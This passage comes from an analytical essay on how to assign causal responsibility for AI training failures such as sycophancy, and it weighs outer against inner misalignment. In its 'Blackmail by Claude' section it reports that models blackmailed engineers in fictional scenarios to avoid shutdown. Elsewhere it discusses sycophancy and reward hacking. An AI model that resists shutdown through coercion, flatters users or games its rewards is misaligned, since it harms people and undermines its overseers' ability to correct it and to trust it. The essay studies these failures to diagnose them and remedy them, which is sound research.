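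Under joint necessity, the flattery already depends on each error, so k is 0 and each gets 1. Under overdetermination, we have to remove one error before the flattery depends on the other, so each gets 1/2. Under preemption, the bias gets 0. The faulty reward gets 1 if we may hold L at 0 while removing the reward, but this assumes that the bias has no effect even though nothing prevents it from acting. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we have to remove the bias first, and the reward gets 1/2.

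These degrees aren't shares of a fixed total. They add up to 2 under joint necessity, 1 under overdetermination, and either 1 or 1/2 under preemption. The total of 1 under overdetermination has no special meaning, since the degrees in the 11–0 election, which is also overdetermined, add up to 11/6.

Degrees of responsibility measure redundancy. If the raters' preference is enough to make a learner with no bias toward flattery flatter users, the faulty reward has a degree of 1. If the learner is also biased enough to flatter users without the faulty reward, the degree falls to 1/2, even though the reward is just as faulty and would have the same effect by itself. Chockler and Halpern suggest using this measure in engineering, where a system can survive the failure of a component with a low degree of responsibility for the system's success.

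The degree also depends on how finely we describe the learner. Suppose the bias comes from the starting weights and the optimizer, and either alone would produce the flattery. If we treat them as two variables, we have to change both before the flattery depends on the reward. The reward's degree then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the starting weights and the optimizer also get 1/3 each.

An investigator who doesn't know which pattern occurred can average over the possibilities. If the three patterns are equally likely and we allow the reward a degree of 1 under preemption, the reward's average is (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or about 0.83, and the bias's is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3, or 0.5. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *blame* as such an average, based on what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none knows who has the only live bullet. The marksman with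 the live bullet bears all the responsibility for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Does causation come in degrees?

Assigning degrees of responsibility still treats causation itself as all-or-nothing. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, describes a dispute over whether causation also comes in degrees. Sara Bernstein, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees are among those who think it does, while Wright thinks a condition either was a cause or was not. Carolina Sartorio, whose polluted lake example appears above, also rejects degrees of causation.

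Kaiserman's compromise is that causation is all-or-nothing, but causes can contribute to different degrees to a *causing*, the event of several causes together producing an effect. Similarly, when two people surround a tree by joining hands, neither surrounds it alone, but the one with longer arms contributes more. Contributing to a causing is different from causing part of the effect. If a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm, the drink didn't cause one part of the crash and the rain another.

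Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by how likely it made the effect, divided by the sum of the same probabilities for all the causes that acted together:

contribution of C₁ = P(F | C₁) / [P(F | C₁) + P(F | C₂) + …]

For example, suppose the flattery needed both errors, and that beforehand the learner had a 40 percent chance of being biased and the reward had an independent 10 percent chance of being faulty. The chance of flattery was then 40 percent given the faulty reward and 10 percent given the biased learner. The errors' contributions are proportional to these chances, so the faulty reward contributed 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, and the bias contributed 20 percent.

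This gives shares of a single outcome that add up to 100 percent, even though the errors interact. But the shares depend on how likely each error was. If the chance of a biased learner had been 10 percent, each error would have contributed 50 percent to the same flattery in the same model. In practice, we would have to estimate these chances from other training runs and, as with variance shares, choose which runs to include. Kaiserman accepts that contributions are relative to a context, which determines what we hold fixed. If we also count the choice of essays as a cause, for instance, the reward and the bias each contribute less.

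The probabilities should also describe what would happen if someone set the factor deliberately. If developers with careless raters also tend to choose biased learners, a faulty reward will correlate with flattery partly because it correlates with the bias. Kaiserman removes such correlations from the measure by using probabilities under interventions.

Braham and van Hees instead count the sufficient sets each factor belongs to, and divide by the total for all factors. With only two errors, this assigns half to each, whether they are jointly necessary or overdetermine the behavior.

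| Measure | Joint necessity | Overdetermination | Preemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 each | 1/2 each | Reward 1 or 1/2, bias 0 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | Reward 1, bias 0 |
| Kaiserman | Shares that add up to 1 | 1 each, in two separate causings | Reward 1, no value for the bias |

(The preemption column assumes that the bias isn't a cause.) Chockler and Halpern's degrees add up to 2 under joint necessity and 1 under overdetermination, while Kaiserman's add up to 1 and 2. These results are compatible because Chockler and Halpern measure how close the outcome came to depending on a factor, while Kaiserman measures how close the factor came to being enough by itself to produce the outcome.

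### Picking out "the" cause

People who ask for *the* cause of a failure often know it had several. Lawyers distinguish causes from conditions. In a dispute over a forest fire, they would normally count the lightning as a cause and the oxygen the fire needed as a condition.

Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock account for such judgments by adding defaults to the causal model, in the form of a ranking of situations by how normal they are. When we test whether a factor is a cause, we may consider only situations that are at least as normal as what actually happened.

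Suppose the flattery needed both errors, and that most raters are accurate but nearly all learners have the bias. To show that the faulty reward was a cause, we imagine the same learner with accurate raters, which is more normal than the actual situation. Showing that the bias was a cause requires imagining a learner without it, which is less normal, so under this test the bias is only a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire. The result would be reversed at a company whose raters have always preferred praise but whose latest model is unusually inclined to give it.

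"Normal" can mean common or proper, and the two can conflict. If most raters break their guidelines by rewarding praise, the faulty reward is common but improper. *Genetic traits and causal explanation* makes a related point about the red-haired children who receive no schooling. People name discrimination as the cause of the children's low test scores, even though their genes are also a cause, probably because they judge the discrimination wrong and perhaps also because someone could stop it.

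Ngo's phrase "caused primarily by" may often express this kind of judgment. Such a judgment can be a good answer to someone who wants to know what was unusual about a training run, but it doesn't mean that the unusual factor contributed more.

### Faulty compared with what?

All these tests compare the actual reward and learner with alternatives. So far the repaired reward has come from accurate raters, but a developer could also use a strict reward, which penalizes undeserved praise heavily enough to outweigh the bias even if bad essays are rare. The table adds this option to the overdetermined case.

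| | Biased learner | Blunt learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty reward | Flatters | Flatters |
| Accurate reward | Flatters | Doesn't flatter |
| Strict reward | Doesn't flatter | Doesn't flatter |

If we compare the faulty reward with the accurate one, either error alone was enough to produce the flattery. If we compare it with the strict one, changing the reward alone prevents the flattery, and changing the learner makes no difference under either reward. In a causal model with only the faulty and strict rewards, the faulty reward is therefore the only cause by every test. Changing only the comparison reward has taken the bias from being as much a cause as the faulty reward to not being a cause.

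The outcome also has to be compared with an alternative. *Genetic traits and causal explanation* gives the example of a man with two legs, one of them slightly bent from a childhood accident. Genes explain why he has two legs rather than one, while the accident explains why one leg is bent rather than straight. Similarly, the faulty reward might explain why a model praises a bad essay instead of criticizing it, while the starting model explains why it calls the essay "luminous" instead of "great".

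We also can't always change one factor without changing the other. A developer may build both the policy and the reward model from the same language model, and the reward model can inherit that language model's values. Christian and colleagues found clear signs of inherited values in some reward models even after those models had been trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though these models were designed to preserve more of the original network.

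Suppose a bias toward praise in the shared language model makes the reward faulty, so that R = B, and that either the bias or the faulty reward is enough to produce flattery. Replacing the language model with one that lacks the bias then corrects both errors and prevents the flattery, but repairing only the reward doesn't. By the but-for test, the bias is therefore a cause of the flattery and the faulty reward isn't. If the two errors had separate origins, neither would be a cause by this test.

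### What can checkpoints show?

The closest measured example of overdetermination concerns real sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open language models after each stage of training. One stage was preference training, in which a model learns from people's or other models' choices between answers. On all three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores before this stage were already at least 92 percent of their scores after it. Preference training, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

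The preference data was faulty too, because it favored sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did. But the models were already sycophantic from earlier training. This could be preemption with the roles reversed, in which the earlier bias caused the sycophancy and the faulty preferences would have caused it otherwise.

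To find out, someone would have to train a non-sycophantic model on the same preferences and see whether it became sycophantic. That would show whether the preferences were a sufficient backup, able to produce the behavior alone. Yang and colleagues didn't run this test. They also note that frontier models, which had been through their own preference training, wrote much of the data for the earlier fine-tuning. Part of the bias may therefore come from another company's faulty reward.

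*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) instead reports that sycophancy emerges during preference training, in experiments with a model from one of the same families. Removing up to 60,000 of the training examples that seemed most responsible had little effect on the sycophancy. By the but-for test, those examples weren't a cause. But we would get the same result if the removed examples and the remaining ones were each enough to produce sycophancy on their own.

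Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found two behaviors with different origins. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, every base model (one with only pretraining) shifted towards that claim, and shifted further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even at equal confidence. The cause of a model's sycophancy could therefore be different for each behavior.

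Yao and colleagues also show why comparing checkpoints can mislead. Training after pretraining widened the gap between the models' favorite option and the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty. A model with a wider gap changes its answer less often, even if a user's claim shifts its preferences just as much. So the tendency to defer may remain even if the rate of changed answers falls.

Testing checkpoints can show when a habit began. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models that learned to choose option A from math questions in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The researchers tested checkpoints on questions without the pattern and compared the finished models with others trained without it. They found that the habit appeared during training and was not simply a bias of the base models.

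In the essay example, checkpoints would show that the flattery began by step 1,000. They wouldn't show that the bias would otherwise have produced it by step 8,000, because the faulty reward had already done so. To find that out, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the flattery began, repair the reward, and continue training to step 10,000. If the model still learned to flatter, the bias was enough to produce flattery without the faulty reward.

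Even then, the actual run might not be a clean case of preemption. A faulty reward and a bias can both affect every update and push the same weights towards praise. For example, the flattery might appear at step 1,000 with both errors, step 1,500 with only the faulty reward, and step 8,000 with only the bias. Either error alone would have produced the flattery by the end of training, but it begins earlier with both. The bias is therefore a but-for cause of the model's flattering at step 1,200, but not of its flattering at step 10,000.

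## Does choosing a remedy require shares?

A developer repairing a model has to choose what to change in the next training run. For each possible change, the developer needs to know what it would achieve, what it would require and what else it would affect.

The invented maze agents walk to a red bucket 90 percent of the time. Repairing the reward and changing the network together prevent most of these trips. The Shapley value assigns 56 percent of the credit to the reward and 44 percent to the network.

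Suppose a customer wants to use the agents in 1,000 new mazes and pays $100 whenever someone has to fetch an agent from a bucket or a cupboard. If the reward still favors every door, agents that stop heading for red things will sometimes walk into cupboards instead. The laboratory could also paint some training doors blue.

| Change | Price | Trips to the bucket | Extra trips to cupboards | Total cost |
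| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 900 | 0 | $90,000 |
| Repair the reward | $40,000 | 100 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Change the network | $15,000 | 200 | 100 | $45,000 |
| Repair the reward and change the network | $55,000 | 50 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Paint some doors | $2,000 | 250 | 150 | $42,000 |

Painting the doors is the best choice, although the doors have no share in the 56–44 split. If that weren't possible, the laboratory should change the network, which has the smaller share. With 5,000 mazes, the cheapest option would be to repair the reward and change the network, for a total of $80,000, although the shares don't depend on the number of mazes.

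Interaction still matters, because we can't work out from this table what painting the doors would achieve after the reward is repaired. But the laboratory can find out by testing both changes together, without dividing the interaction between them.

Before anyone has tested a remedy, a rough idea of the shares could help researchers decide where to look first. It could also mislead them, as it would for phenylketonuria, which is treated with a diet even though genes can explain all the variation in who has it.

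### Blackmail by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from many developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) gives two main hypotheses about the cause. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or the behavior might have come from the pretrained model and post-training failed to discourage it. Anthropic now believes the second explanation is "largely responsible". Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the model in the blackmail scenarios was acting as an agent with tools.

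"Largely" is a rough share, but it didn't show Anthropic which remedy to use. A longer account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), compares several sets of extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 by how often the model misbehaved in three tests, one of which involved blackmail.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
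| The model resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times larger, and the model trained on it did best on a broader test of misaligned behavior. Training on scenarios close to the tests can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

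The researchers also tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining, using documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. They could compare all these remedies without knowing what percentage of the blackmail came from the pretrained model.

They treat the success of the remedies as evidence for their diagnosis, but this evidence is fairly weak, since good examples might also have outweighed a faulty reward. Misbehavior also fell during the ordinary reinforcement learning they tested, which is stronger evidence because a reward that encouraged blackmail should have increased it.

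### How much would the rewards have to change?

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo suggests diagnosing a misbehavior by how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent it. The failure is clearly an objective error if correcting a few training examples would be easy and have a large effect, and clearly a generalization error if the learner is so strongly biased towards the behavior that changing the rewards would hardly help.

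Many failures would fall between the two. Ngo discusses a similar question about models that keep learning after deployment, whose goals might take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates to change. He thinks the idea is useful as a spectrum, without an exact boundary.

To place a failure on the spectrum, we need a unit for the size of a change, such as the number of training labels changed. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) looked for the fewest labels they would have to change to reverse a simple classifier's prediction. In one case, they deliberately mislabeled 1,000 of the 9,632 examples used to train a hate speech detector. The detector then classified "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech, and correcting one label fixed this.

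But a small number doesn't show that the labels were wrong. For many test sentences, changing fewer than 2 percent of the labels reversed the prediction, and this can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The number did fall as the researchers added more wrong labels, up to half of the data, so it partly reflects the quality of the feedback. It also depends on the learner, since classifiers using features from BERT, a pretrained language model, typically needed more changes than those using simple word counts.

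For a reward function, we could instead count the situations in which the reward has to change. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repair a faulty reward by adding a learned correction. They collect preferences between the trained agent's behavior and that of a reference policy, then fit the correction to those preferences. Correcting the reward for only a few moves may be enough to make the best policy optimal again.

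A developer can usually make the correction in more than one way. If the reward ranks a bad attempt above a good one, the developer can lower the reward for the bad attempt or raise it for the good one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favor lowering the reward for the bad attempt, because they expect most faulty rewards to be too generous. We could define the size of the change as the size of the smallest sufficient correction, but the smallest by number of moves may not be the smallest by total reward or by number of human judgments required.

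### Tracing a behavior to training examples

Ngo suggested using *training data attribution*, which assigns responsibility for a model's outputs to its training examples. A common approach uses gradients to estimate how a behavior would change if an example had more or less weight in training. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes such methods as noisy and computationally demanding, and uses the network's internal activations instead. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple probes, which look for a direction in those activations, can do about as well and run more than ten times faster.

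The closest test of Ngo's idea is probably Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). After preference training, the language model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The researchers ranked the model's 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched this change in behavior. They then changed the data and repeated the preference training.

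| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss in tests of math, following instructions or excessive refusal |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at math |
| Remove data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No loss in math |

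In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The feedback was faulty and correcting it helped a lot, so this seems to be an objective error by Ngo's measure. But 30,000 pairs is 8 percent of the data, and it is unclear whether that counts as "a few". The ranking cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge. Dollars may be a more useful unit for a developer than the number of pairs.

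The choice of unit matters even more for sycophancy. As we saw, removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs hardly reduced the sycophancy of a later OLMo model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* also reports an experiment that reversed every preference in a set of about 125,000 pairs. The originally preferred answers had all come from a large, sycophantic model and the rejected ones from a small, much less sycophantic model. The trained model gave up correct answers under pressure about 12 percent of the time before preference training, 35 percent after training on the original preferences, and 0.6 percent after training on the reversed ones.

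Reversing the preferences changes every label, which suggests a generalization error, but it is only one change if we count design decisions, which suggests an objective error. The reversal isn't a practical remedy, because it rewards the weaker model's answers. The researchers instead recommend using models that are about equally sycophantic to supply the preferred and rejected answers.

### When attribution fails

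Some behaviors don't seem to come from any small set of examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and looked for the sources of seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, removing the 10 percent of examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing 10 percent at random. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but the model kept saying it. Removing all the bold type from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

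The attribution methods did work in one test. When the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, removing the 6,000 that a language model judge ranked highest reduced misaligned answers from 18.7 percent to zero. Their best guess is that the model had already learned the other habits as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning on chats brings out. Training on coding problems alone also produced the habits, though some were weaker. If this is right, it makes sense to attribute them to the learner, as Ngo's measure does. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which did decrease when the flagged examples were removed.

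Even when every training example is bad, some affect the model more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad career advice, after which 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. The influence rankings worked best on the model the researchers had used to calculate them. Ngo's measure, the amount of feedback that has to change, therefore depends partly on the learner.

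Attribution is even less reliable in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, gave a small language model a bonus for including a made-up word in its answers to a particular prompt. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the answers that had earned the bonus and retraining reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random answers had no effect, so the bonus was a cause. But the attribution methods couldn't reliably identify the answers responsible. Much of their apparent success came from finding training steps with large gradients, and a method that used no information about the habit did about as well. The results for individual answers changed between training runs, and even between two sets of answers from the same trained model. For now, a developer would have to retrain the model to measure how much a change in the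 rewards helps.

### Ease of repair and cause

Even with an agreed unit and perfect attribution, Ngo's measure would show how easily changing the rewards could prevent a failure, not what caused it. For example, the model that comments on users' essays can become a flatterer even with accurate raters if it learns with a bias towards praise. A severe penalty for undeserved praise would prevent this, so by Ngo's measure the flattery looks like an objective error, although none of the original rewards was wrong.

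Ngo might reply that he meant correcting mistakes, since he writes of "easily-corrected" examples. That reading excludes the severe penalty, but it doesn't help when the flattery is overdetermined. Accurate raters won't prevent the flattery then, because the learner's bias is enough to produce it. The measure therefore points to a generalization error, even though the faulty reward could also have produced the flattery by itself.

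This is less of a problem for someone choosing a remedy. A developer needs to know how much effort the easiest effective change to the rewards would take, and could get that figure from Ngo's measure. The developer would also need the corresponding figures for changes to the training data and the learner.

### Planning without labels

Shah, whose quiz about pull requests drew inconsistent answers, advises researchers not to classify failures as outer or inner. He thinks the distinction is more useful for planning. Developers would decide what counts as good feedback, then build a process that provides it. They would also look for new situations in which the system would behave badly, and fix the behavior by adding those situations to training or changing the architecture.

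Even for planning, he prefers terms such as "feedback quality" and "data distribution", which refer to things developers can inspect and change. Goodfire's mislabeled pairs were a problem with feedback quality, and the lack of tool use in Claude 4's alignment training was one with the data distribution. A developer can work on both problems without deciding which is the main cause. The terms don't cover every remedy neatly, though. Recontextualization, for instance, changes the prompt after the model answers and before it is trained on that answer.

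### Does a reward have to express the goal?

Alex Turner objects to the split even as a plan. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he considers it extremely hard and unnecessary first to write an objective that captures what people want, and then to train a system to care only about that objective.

His main reason is that a reward doesn't have to express the designers' goal. In training, a reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Rewarding lifted paws is a poor statement of the trainer's goal, but it helps the dog learn to stand.

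Turner makes a similar argument about people. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends isn't trying to maximize the reward signals in his brain, although those signals helped form his values. In Turner's view, human values have only arisen through what alignment researchers would call inner alignment failures. He also warns that a system caring only about a high score has a reason to look for mistakes in the scoring.

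If Turner is right, a developer who finds that a reward doesn't match the goal shouldn't automatically repair it, because the mismatch might be harmless or even useful. But the developer then needs to predict which computations the reward will strengthen, and Turner regards controlling how a system generalizes as the central difficulty. The usual view is that training produces a system that earns a high reward. Turner reports that Shah compares this view to Newtonian mechanics and Turner's own to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. The usual view was good enough to explain why the boat in CoastRunners circled the lagoon.

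### The case for two checks

Some researchers keep the split because it divides a large problem into parts. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted by Turner, doesn't think we can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan, in which we first develop an objective that adequately captures what people want and then build a system that has internalized it.

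Later definitions by Hubinger, which Turner also quotes, turn the steps into two checks. The first is whether a model that optimizes the chosen reward would be desirable. The second is whether training will produce a model that optimizes that reward. If both answers are yes, training will produce a desirable model. As with Dalrymple's two conditions, this conclusion doesn't depend on how much either error would have contributed to a failure.

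The checks also let people specialize in one problem without first solving the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked on repairing rewards, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed a reliable reward and worked on training agents to pursue it in rare situations. But someone has to combine the results, because better training on a faulty reward can make an agent more likely to walk into a cupboard.

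Turner's strongest reply is that nobody knows how to pass the first check for a real-world task, even one as simple as copying a strawberry and then doing nothing else. That is a good reason not to require every training method to pass the checks. They are still useful as a list of places to look when a system behaves badly.

### Agents that ask for help

Researchers can work on one part of the problem, as a 2026 research agenda on generalization does. It covers failures that occur when an AI system meets situations unlike those in its training, but not problems that had already appeared in training. Its author argues that designers can't write a reward in advance that is correct for every situation. If a robot learned to make coffee in training that included only uncluttered surfaces, for example, that training leaves open whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral.

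The agenda therefore covers how a system can detect an unfamiliar situation and what it should do then. The proposed response is to ask for help or do something safe. In CoinRun, a simple rule of asking for help after a while on an unsolved level worked better than sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar levels. In another project, researchers told language model agents that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. This raised their safety scores by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03.

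The instruction to quit takes little effort to add and has few side effects, and a developer can add it without retraining the model or finding out why it takes risks. How well asking for help works, however, depends on the quality of the feedback. A maze agent that stops at an unfamiliar door and asks what to do will still end up in a cupboard if the person who answers thinks any door is acceptable.
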